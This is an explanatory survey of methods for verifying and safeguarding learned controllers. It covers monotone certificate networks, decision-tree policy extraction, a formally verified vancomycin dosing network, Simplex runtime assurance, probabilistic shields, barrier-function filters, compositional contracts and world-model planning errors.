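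The certificate is a new kind of neural network, which the paper calls a Max-Monotone Network. ReLU networks with no negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. The new design can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function. It takes the minimum of several monotone branches, each of which starts from the largest of several weighted sums of the inputs. Training succeeds only if the total violation of the conditions reaches exactly zero. Otherwise, the algorithm refines the boxes and tries again, and it may still fail.

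On a model of interacting populations, the new method needed 9 simulator queries and 5 seconds for 2 state variables, and 107 queries and 10 seconds for 100. Fossil 2.0, an existing tool that searches for counterexamples, solved the two-variable problem in 48 seconds but did not solve the three-variable one within 12 hours. A method based on Lipschitz bounds needed a million samples for two variables and also failed at three. The new method certified a road network with 1,000 states in nine minutes and a power grid model with 13,659 states in 13 minutes. Both are far larger than the six-variable systems in the 2026 competitions, though the competition systems do not have to be monotone.

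The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of states as long as the number of boxes doesn't grow, which is not guaranteed. On a two-state traffic model, four boxes were too few, and the algorithm needed 103,000 boxes. A more general version of the conditions extends several steps ahead, which allows larger boxes. For the large road network, it extended 50,000 steps ahead.

Many robots do not satisfy the assumptions. A robot approaching a closed aisle should brake harder as it gets closer, so its commanded acceleration must decrease as its position increases. Alavi and colleagues' controller design method requires commands that increase with the state, so it excludes this controller. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but every system in their experiments was already monotone.

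### Replacing the network with a copy

Another option is to leave the network as it is and verify a simpler model that imitates it, such as a decision tree. Each node in the tree compares one input with a threshold, for example "is the obstacle closer than two metres?", and each endpoint, or leaf, gives an action. The action is the same throughout the box of states that a leaf covers, so a tree with 400 leaves has only 400 cases to check.

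*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for extracting such trees. VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records which action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, fits a new tree to all the data so far, and repeats. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, which keeps the tree small. For the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes played perfectly, while the older method DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image.

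It took less than three seconds per game state to find how far the state could change before the tree chose a different action. On a comparable network, Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Today's verifiers are much faster, so the tree's advantage is probably smaller now.

These proofs apply only to the tree copied from the network, so an owner who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree. On a simplified version of Pong, the verifier found that a 31-node tree could miss the ball if it started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. They added one node to the tree and then proved, in under five seconds, that it never loses.

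*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A tree that is easy to verify can also be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't follow a deep tree's calculations themselves. A tree is a program made of if-statements, and other researchers learn policies as more general short programs, but the same paper observes that these methods need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model to explain the result.

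A finite abstraction can give a guarantee about the original network. It groups the states of the system into a finite number of classes and estimates how likely each class is to follow another under the network's policy. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of reaching a bad class. If the abstraction's probabilities for the next step are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, its answer for $T$ steps is off by at most $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a calculated collision risk of 1% over 100 steps means the real risk is at most 11%. Over 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

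The error also has to be measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) says that current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Its example is a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor, which then finds a rarely used shortcut. Because the model's data include no forklifts there, it predicts that the shortcut is safe.

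### A drug-dosing controller with a proof

The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that chooses a dose every 12 hours and proved that, in a simplified model of the body, the doses never push the concentration above a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long treatment lasts. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, and takes five inputs: the drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

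The proof depends on reducing the whole treatment to a condition on one dose. After each dose, the concentration it adds rises to a peak and then falls. In the model, the time of the peak doesn't depend on the size of the dose, and the height is proportional to it. If $c$ is the current concentration, $f(c)$ the dose and $p$ the peak that one unit of the drug adds, the condition is

$$c + p\,f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

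If the limit is 20 units, the current concentration is 15 and each 100 milligrams adds at most 1 unit, the dose can be at most 500 milligrams. By the time of the next dose, the effects of all the earlier doses are past their peaks and can only decline, so the same argument applies.

The team wrote the condition in Vehicle, a language for specifications of neural networks. Vehicle translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou, which checks the condition for every allowed combination of the five inputs. Vehicle also passes the condition to Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Rocq, the team proved by induction on the number of doses that any function satisfying the condition keeps the concentration within the limit.

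Several design decisions made this possible. The condition is linear in the network's input and output, as Vehicle requires, and all the exponentials describing how the body absorbs and clears the drug are in the Rocq part. The network uses only ReLUs, which Marabou can handle. The safety argument uses only the concentration, although the other four inputs can also influence the dose. The constants that differ between patients are parameters, so the Rocq proof works for any suitable values, but Marabou has to check the network for each set of values.

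Marabou can't handle some non-strict inequalities, so the specification splits the condition in two. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network's dose must be below a tiny threshold, and the proof treats any dose that small as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero to match the proof.

The trusted base is still large. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the theorem. The total concentration in the theorem includes only the drug from the controller's own doses, not any already in the blood at the start. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections, and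 a controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety condition.

### What the constraints cost

Each of these constraints rules out some functions that an ordinary network could learn, so some loss of performance is expected. The measured losses vary widely. The largest in the table comes from *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), which applied a Lipschitz bound to a small language model.

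| Constraint | Task | With it | Without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons trained to be stable | Reading digits, 1.9 million parameters | 99.0% correct | 99.1% to 99.3% correct | Liu and colleagues |
| Decision tree, 769 nodes | Pong | Score of 21 | Score of 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Decision tree, 9,757 nodes | Simulated running robot | Reward of 4,014 | Reward of 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
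| Lipschitz constant below 10 | Predicting internet text, 145 million parameters | 21% correct | 39.4% correct | *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* |

On small tasks, making a network easier to verify often lowers its accuracy only slightly, but the loss depends on which methods are combined. When Liu and colleagues added their penalty to an older form of stability training, the share of pictures they could verify on the largest digit network rose from 1.5% to 88.5%, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. When they added it to standard adversarial training on a smaller network, accuracy fell by almost four points and they could verify fewer pictures. The competition's shrunken vision transformers recognise only 60% to 62% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. Part of that gap is probably due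 to adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy.

Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers can now be made large. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from further growth. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion, and the results kept improving with size. But each certificate covers only small changes to one image.

The obstacle remained for language models in 2025. The Lipschitz-bounded transformer needed a bound of $10^{264}$ to match the ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy. With a bound that large, the distance within which an answer provably stays the same is practically zero, so the guarantee is not useful.

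## Can a small checked component make an unverified policy safe?

Engineers who can't verify a policy can put a small trusted program between it and the motors. The policy proposes an action, the program checks it, and a simple fallback takes over if the check fails. The proof has to cover only the check and the fallback, so it holds for any policy.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast sorting program may have bugs, but it is easy to check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow program with a correctness proof sorts the list instead. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

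### Two controllers and a switch

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Minimum-distance rules for automated cars and programs that check a language model's tool calls follow a similar pattern.

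*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that might only be able to stop the machine, and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes, and identifies the switching rule as the main design problem.

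The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. For example, a warehouse robot that brakes at one metre per second squared is 2.1 metres from a closed aisle and moving towards it at 1.9 metres per second. It could stop within 1.8 metres, so it is safe for now. The policy's next action would be to accelerate at one metre per second squared for 0.1 seconds. The robot would then be 1.9 metres from the aisle but would need 2 metres to stop. The monitor must reject this action, because by the next check the robot could no longer stop before the aisle.

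For more complicated machines, the monitor can compute the set of states the machine could reach in the next few moments, if it can do so fast enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this for learned controllers. It also points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it replaces. For example, a delivery robot's fallback doesn't need to be able to make deliveries.

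But the robot still has to finish its work. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the fallback in the traditional design keeps control forever once it takes over. They add a rule for returning control to the neural controller, which they retrain after it proposes an unsafe action. Their test cases include an artificial pancreas and a rover in a field of obstacles.

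The fallback normally needs its own safety proof, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace that proof. One way is to always keep a checked escape manoeuvre ready. The monitor simulates the proposed action followed by an escape manoeuvre. If the simulated path is safe and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe, the machine takes the action and stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre it stored one step earlier. In one of the paper's case studies, the architecture provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

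### Computing which actions to allow

A shield makes a similar check on every action and can account for chance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a common way to build one. Engineers first write a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. They include only what matters for safety, such as a cart's position but not its cargo.

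A program then computes $\beta(s)$, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ that any policy could achieve. It is 1 in unsafe states. Elsewhere, it is the smallest solution of

$$\beta(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ and then acting as safely as possible. The simplest shield allows an action if this risk is below a fixed limit.

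Value iteration, the standard way to find $\beta$, starts with estimates of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applies the equation repeatedly. The estimates rise towards the true values, so stopping early underestimates the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants that produce an upper bound.

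For a worked example, consider a robot whose route has 50 crossings, at each of which it might hit another cart.

| Situation | Action | What happens | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a crossing | Detour | Reaches the next crossing | 0% |
| At a crossing | Cross slowly | 90% next crossing, 10% close call | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| At a crossing | Cross fast | 78% next crossing, 20% close call, 2% collision | 20% × 10% + 2% = 4% |
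| Close call | Brake | 90% next crossing, 10% collision | 10% |
| Close call | Swerve | 70% next crossing, 30% collision | 30% |

At a crossing, $\beta$ is 0 because the robot can take the detour every time. In a close call, $\beta$ is 10%, the risk of braking. With a limit of 1%, the shield allows detours and slow crossings but blocks fast ones. In a close call, both actions exceed the limit, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the less risky one, braking.

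### From a limit per step to a budget for the whole run

A limit of 1% sounds strict, but the robot can take that risk at every crossing. If it crosses slowly 50 times, the probability of at least one collision is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

The shield never made a mistake by its own rule. The rule limits each decision, and the owner cares about the whole journey.

Suppose the owner accepts a 5% risk for the journey. The simplest fix is to divide this equally, giving each crossing a limit of 0.1%. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove that for any policy, step limits that add up to no more than the total keep the whole run within that total, provided the fallback is safe enough from the start. But they point out that equal shares are usually too cautious. The robot could never cross slowly, because a slow crossing carries a 1% risk, so it would have to make 50 detours.

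The 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead adds the remaining budget to the state. The agent chooses an action and a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if each next state's budget is at least that state's $\beta$ and the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is at most the current budget.

At the first crossing, the robot has a risk budget of 5%. Crossing slowly carries a 10% chance of a close call, after which the robot needs a budget of at least 10%. Allowing for that outcome uses 1 percentage point of the original budget. The other 4 points cover the remaining 90% of cases, so the budget after an uneventful crossing is about 4.4%. Repeating this calculation shows that the robot may cross slowly up to six times, provided it has no close call. After a close call or the sixth crossing, it takes only detours. The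 total risk is 4.7%.

The guarantee covers training as well as use, but it assumes that engineers know the safety-relevant probabilities. In small simulated worlds, the largest with over 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout. In the grid worlds, they also earned the maximum reward or close to it. They usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly when the safe route was hard to find.

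In theory, this method gives up almost no reward, because the best safe policy remains available. In practice, the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the method with their own simpler shield, which uses step limits, on four small problems, again with known probabilities. The simpler shield earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Each method's measured safety fell just below the target on one problem, within sampling error.

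They also suggest a less wasteful way to set the step limits. The shield keeps a running risk budget and subtracts only the risk of failing at the current step. If it subtracted future risk as well, it would count that risk twice.

### Why some safe policies get blocked

A shield that tolerates no risk makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both when the tolerated risk is between 0 and 100%.

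The proof uses a fork where the agent goes left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action and an action that certainly fails, and the overall probability of failure may not exceed 50%. A policy that fails on only one side is therefore acceptable, but one that fails on both isn't. When the agent arrives on the left and chooses the failing action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, and if it always allows such actions, it lets the unacceptable one through.

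A shield can still be built so that the risks it permits are fixed in advance. Heck and colleagues build one from logs of the agent's behaviour. Their method starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through the logged choices one by one, adding a choice if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. At the fork, the shield permits the failing action on whichever side appears first in the log and blocks it on the other.

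The table shows their results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety, with a failure limit of 20%. Each shield's column gives the failure rate and then the share of the agent's chosen actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Fixed limit per step | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% allowed | 12.5%, 74% allowed | 12.5%, 97% allowed |
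| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 9.7%, 91% allowed |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24.0%, 100% allowed | 20.0%, 66% allowed |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 20.0%, 74% allowed |

The fixed limit broke the 20% threshold on two of the four tasks. In power management it allowed every action, even when the researchers lowered the threshold to 1%. It did better than the log-based shield on the large delivery task, but nothing guaranteed that in advance. The zero-risk shield blocked 98% of the corridor agent's actions, even though the agent was already within the limit.

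TempestPy, a Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, builds a shield from a model, a safety property and a threshold, and connects it to standard training programs. The threshold applies to each action separately. At zero, the shield rules out failure in the model as long as the agent starts somewhere it can stay safe. At 1%, the risk can add up over many actions, as in the example of the 50 crossings. In a simulated world with slippery tiles next to lava, agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while an unshielded agent kept having them. These results are useful evidence about those agents, but they don't bound the risk of a whole run.

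### Filters for continuous motion

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a shield of this kind would first have to divide them into boxes. A control barrier function avoids this. It is a barrier certificate $B$ with the weaker condition that Vertovec and colleagues verify, which ensures that a safe command exists but not that the policy chooses it. A safety filter closes that gap by changing the command when necessary. It applies the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the policy's proposal and satisfies

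$$\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0$$

This is the third condition for a barrier certificate, except that $F$ now depends on the command as well as the state. For many machines, $F$ changes in proportion to the command, so the filter only has to solve a small optimisation problem, which a computer can do many times per second.

For the braking robot and its certificate $B=d-\tfrac12v^2$, choosing $\alpha(B)=B$ turns the inequality into a limit on the acceleration $a$:

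$$a\le \frac{B}{v}-1$$

At 2 metres per second and 4 metres from the aisle, $B$ is 2, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 3 metres, it must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or harder, and if the policy asks to accelerate, the filter applies that much braking instead. At 2 metres, the filter applies full braking. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever $B\ge 0$, so in this model the filter always has a command that satisfies it.

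On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. If it were two metres from the aisle and moving at 2 metres per second, the filter would accept its state, but the robot would enter the aisle at 1.4 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. The theorem is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet floor allows. Engineers could assume the weaker braking everywhere, but that would double the stopping distance the filter allows for and slow the robot down on dry floors too.

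### When the model comes from data

Shields have the same problem with probabilities. If engineers observe 10 close calls in 100 slow crossings, their best estimate of the rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. If they have equally limited data on braking, the risk of a slow crossing could be 3.1% instead of 1%. With 20,000 observations of each, the 3.1% falls to 1.1%.

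Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that use probability intervals and assume the worst probabilities within them. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield allows meets the safety limit. In their experiments, they set the confidence that all the intervals are correct at 95%.

The method needs samples of every action in every state, which usually requires a simulator. It also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Otherwise, no amount of data can rule out a rare event that nobody has seen.

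With few samples, agents with robust shields earned less reward than agents whose shields used the true probabilities, and on one version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide to build a robust shield at all. With up to 20,000 samples per action and state, the two groups earned similar rewards. Agents whose shields treated the best estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when data was limited. These measurements are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the argument for the robust shields is mainly the proof.

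Goodall and Belardinelli's system can also learn its model during training. The guarantee then holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Halving the permitted error in the model quadruples the number of tries their formula requires. Another version estimates the risk directly, without a model, but its guarantee applies only once the estimates have converged. Neither guarantee applies early in training, when the agent knows least about the dangers, whereas a known model gives protection from the first step.

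A third approach uses a critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of each action. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give the agent a cost budget and mix in the safest known action whenever its choices would exceed the budget. If the critic's error is never more than $\Delta$, the expected cost is at most

$$\text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The bound is also an average, so it allows some runs to cost much more than others.

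The method needs no model and works with continuous motion, so it is more widely usable than the others. On four of the six simulated robot tasks, the agents kept to the cost limit, though on two of them only after a few early steps. On the other two tasks, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, average costs stayed near or below the limit, but the agents earned less reward than two methods that exceeded the limit.

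### Observation, fallback and blocking

Even a shield with a perfect model depends on correct information about the current state. TempestPy requires the user to write a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model. This function and the perception system that supplies the observations are both part of the trusted base, because the shield will approve a move into an aisle where the camera has missed a person. Engineers can include the probability of missed detections in the model, but they then need a reliable estimate of it.

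The fallback also has to suit the rule. A cart can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, so it needs a manoeuvre that avoids other aircraft and the ground. Even for a cart, stopping wouldn't be enough if the rule were that it must never share an aisle with a person, because a cart stopped in an aisle would break the rule as soon as someone walked in.

A shield can also be so cautious that the agent can't do its job. On the two tasks with goals and hazards, the older method PPO-Saute stayed within the safety limit but earned almost no reward. If the warehouse in the example had no detours, a zero-risk shield would stop the robot at the first crossing, since even a slow crossing carries some risk.

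Finally, the models have to be small. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. One robot on a floor with 100 cells has 100 possible positions, but ten robots have $10^{20}$ combinations of positions. To shield a whole fleet, engineers would have to simplify the model. For instance, they could give each robot its own shield that assumes the worst about the other robots, but these shields would block more actions.

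## Does an explicit world model and planner make an agent easier to verify?

Giving each robot in a fleet its own shield, with a worst-case assumption about the other robots, is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. In this method, engineers prove a property of one part of a system assuming the rest behaves in a certain way, then show separately that the assumption holds. Much of the argument for modular agents depends on this method.

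### Combining contracts

A part's contract consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. The notation $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle P\rangle$ means that any system which contains part $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for two parts:

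$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle P\rangle\qquad \langle \mathit{true}\rangle\,M_2\,\langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}\rangle\,M_1\parallel M_2\,\langle P\rangle}$$

The statement below the line follows from the two above it. If $M_1$ ensures $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ ensures $A$ unconditionally, then $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together ensure $P$.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot has three contracts:

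- Perception puts every obstacle on the map, within 0.3 metres of its true position.
- The planner keeps the robot's planned path more than 0.5 metres from every obstacle on the map.
- The controller keeps the robot within 0.2 metres of the planned path.

In the worst case, the obstacle is 0.3 metres closer than the map shows and the robot has strayed 0.2 metres towards it. The gap is still more than 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 metres, so they don't touch. If some of the obstacles are people, the 0.3 metres must also cover how far they walk before the next camera frame.

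The proof doesn't depend on how perception works. If the owner buys a camera that is accurate to 0.2 metres, only the perception contract needs new evidence, and the planner can reduce its margin to 0.4 metres. With an end-to-end policy, a new camera would usually require retraining the network and verifying all of it again.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the rule does not support circular reasoning. Suppose the camera is accurate only when the robot drives slowly, and the robot slows down only when the map correctly shows an obstacle nearby. Each guarantee depends on the other, so neither can be proved first. The owner could remove this circularity by capping the robot's speed whatever the map shows.

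### When perception keeps its contract most of the time

Suppose perception is within 0.3 metres in 99.9% of frames. At 10 frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so perception violates the contract in about 36 of them, and the proof doesn't cover those frames.

Most of these failures would probably be harmless, because an error can cause a collision only if it occurs near an obstacle, is in the dangerous direction, and lasts long enough. At two metres per second, the robot travels only 20 centimetres per frame. But consecutive errors often have the same cause. If a dark aisle produces all 36 in a row, the robot drives for 3.6 seconds, or about seven metres, with a wrong map. The failure rate per frame therefore can't bound the collision risk without evidence about how failures cluster.

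Making failures rare enough to ignore is hard. Even if failures were independent, keeping the chance of any failure in an eight-hour shift to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 29 million frames. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 86 million frames without a failure, or 100 days of continuous driving.

Păsăreanu and colleagues had a similar problem with an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, using a 24-layer network to estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers treated the controller and the aircraft's motion as $M_1$, and the camera and network as $M_2$. A program then computed the weakest assumption about $M_2$ that keeps the aircraft safe. This assumption allows every sequence of estimates that can't lead to an accident, including some with wrong estimates. For example, when the aircraft is far to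 one side and turned sharply in a certain direction, the network may mistake the position for central or the heading for straight, but not both.

With 303 possible estimates, $M_1$ had 92,709 states, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds. Proving that the network satisfies the assumption was infeasible, partly because nobody can precisely model the camera and all possible conditions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts when the estimates violate it. With the monitor, the model of the system was safe, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitor preserves the guarantee by interrupting the journey, which requires that the aircraft can always stop safely.

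Another option is to derive the contract from data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, deliberately loose descriptions of what a perception module might output. Researchers have used them to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they could only test whether the real module conforms to the contract. Proofs that include the camera are possible when the scene is simple enough to describe completely, which a warehouse is not. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) gives sound bounds for three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

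### What an explicit plan makes possible

When a policy reacts one step at a time, a checker can inspect only its next action, whereas a planner produces a whole sequence that can be checked before the robot moves. A shield with a limit of 1% per step would allow every slow crossing in the earlier example. A checker given a plan with ten of these crossings can calculate a total risk of 9.6% and reject the route before the robot sets off.

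For plans made of discrete steps, engineers often describe the world in PDDL, a language for specifying each action's preconditions and effects. For example, entering aisle 7 might require the aisle to be empty. A standard program called VAL checks whether a plan is valid under this description. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses VAL on plans from language models and simulates them step by step to find the first error, so that a correction can address that step.

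The check is reliable only if the description is accurate. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model writes the description and a conventional planner solves it. The paper notes that the planner's guarantees hold only relative to the generated description. *DUPLEX* (2026) restricts the language model to extracting facts, which a fixed script converts into PDDL. This rules out syntax errors, but the language model can still leave out a fact. Sometimes the planner then finds no solution, which makes the mistake visible. But if the missing fact is that a person is in aisle 7, the planner could find a valid plan that goes through that aisle.

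Engineers can also test a plan in a second model before the agent carries it out. For example, they could take a route planned for a dry floor and simulate it on a wet one. This helps only where the two models make different mistakes.

Separate parts make it easier to locate the fault after an accident. If the map showed an occupied aisle as empty, perception failed. If the map correctly showed the person but the plan went through them anyway, the planner failed. Errors in a world model can be harder to identify. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that records of normal operation can't always show whether a loss came from the world model or from how the planner used it.

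Suppose a robot's route takes ten minutes longer than the best one. To work out how much of the delay is due to the world model rather than the planner, an investigator must know which route the planner would have chosen with a correct model and how long that route would have taken. The records cover only the routes the robot took. In the worst case, no estimate of the planner's share of the delay is better than always guessing five minutes, however many journeys the records include. The investigator therefore has to experiment, for instance by trying the other routes.

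### Planners seek out their models' errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result. Some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them. The more plans the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that the model is badly wrong about.

For example, suppose many plans all pass an obstacle with the same clearance, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. For a randomly chosen plan, the average error is zero. If the planner picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance out of ten, the model overestimates that plan's clearance by 15 centimetres on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 32 centimetres. Testing the model on random plans would therefore make it look much safer than it is in use.

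Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models that learn from images. In their Wall task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples similar ones and repeats. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems. The success rate fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving.

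The model's predictions couldn't be used to reliably identify the bad plans, because the planner had selected plans that the same model predicted would work well. The best score based on those predictions reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good plans from bad. On Wall, the cause was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal.

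The table compares several remedies on Wall. The last column gives the share of problems that the planner solved at some point in its 30 rounds but whose final plan failed.

| Change | Solved by the final plan | Solved, then lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 37% |
| Check the actions against the predicted states | 76% | 10% |
| Correct the training data with the simulator | 82% | 5% |

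The check in the third row uses a small second network to infer the actions from the predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. Penalising disagreement among five world models also helped, but less, solving 61% of problems. This may be because models trained on the same faulty data share some of its errors.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner lost between 0% and 68% of the problems it had solved, and at least 14% in seven combinations. The check improved results in all seven. Where losses were low, it brought no significant gain, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. Replanning also helped. With a shorter search and a second attempt, the standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems, about as many as with the check. But a second attempt only helps if the first did no harm, and these experiments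 measured missed goals, not accidents. The same selection effect would apply to a planner that relies on a learned model to predict collisions.

As another remedy, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes running the planner's action sequences in a simulator and retraining the model on the outcomes. This requires an accurate simulator. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models are better at judging plans than at generating them, and improves control without changing the learned model.

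### How far a learned world model can be verified

Engineers have long used simplified physical models that come with error bounds. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) reports that no accepted method can certify comparable bounds for a neural world model in advance. The available methods give weaker guarantees.

Conformal prediction is a common way to bound a model's error. It measures the model's errors on held-out examples and sets a bound that a new error will exceed only with a chosen probability. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to plan from camera images. Its planner surrounds the predicted path with a tube that allows for model error, and keeps the whole tube out of states that a learned classifier labels unsafe. To keep the risk of exceeding the error bound to 5% over 50 steps, the method allows a 0.1% risk per step. This requires at least 999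 held-out examples, because with fewer the bound is infinite.

The guarantee assumes that the world model's errors in use resemble its errors on the held-out data. This assumption is harder to satisfy when the planner favors plans that look better than they are because of model errors. Nath and colleagues address the problem by calibrating on varied runs and keeping the planner in regions that the data cover, but this doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

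Zhu and colleagues check individual decisions instead. They show that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, while a large error about something irrelevant may not affect the decision. Their system follows the world model only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error. On three tool-calling benchmarks, a small language model succeeded 63.5% of the time without a world model, 50.8% when it always followed one, and 91.6% when it used this rule.

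Worst-case certificates require much more data. Take a ten-step task on a floor with 100 positions and four possible actions. To certify with 95% confidence that one plan beats another by a tenth of the maximum total reward, the formula requires about 1.3 million trials of every action in every position, even if the learned model is perfect. An owner may not need to certify everything, though. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent reliably achieves certain goals involving a particular transition, its predictions about that transition must be accurate.

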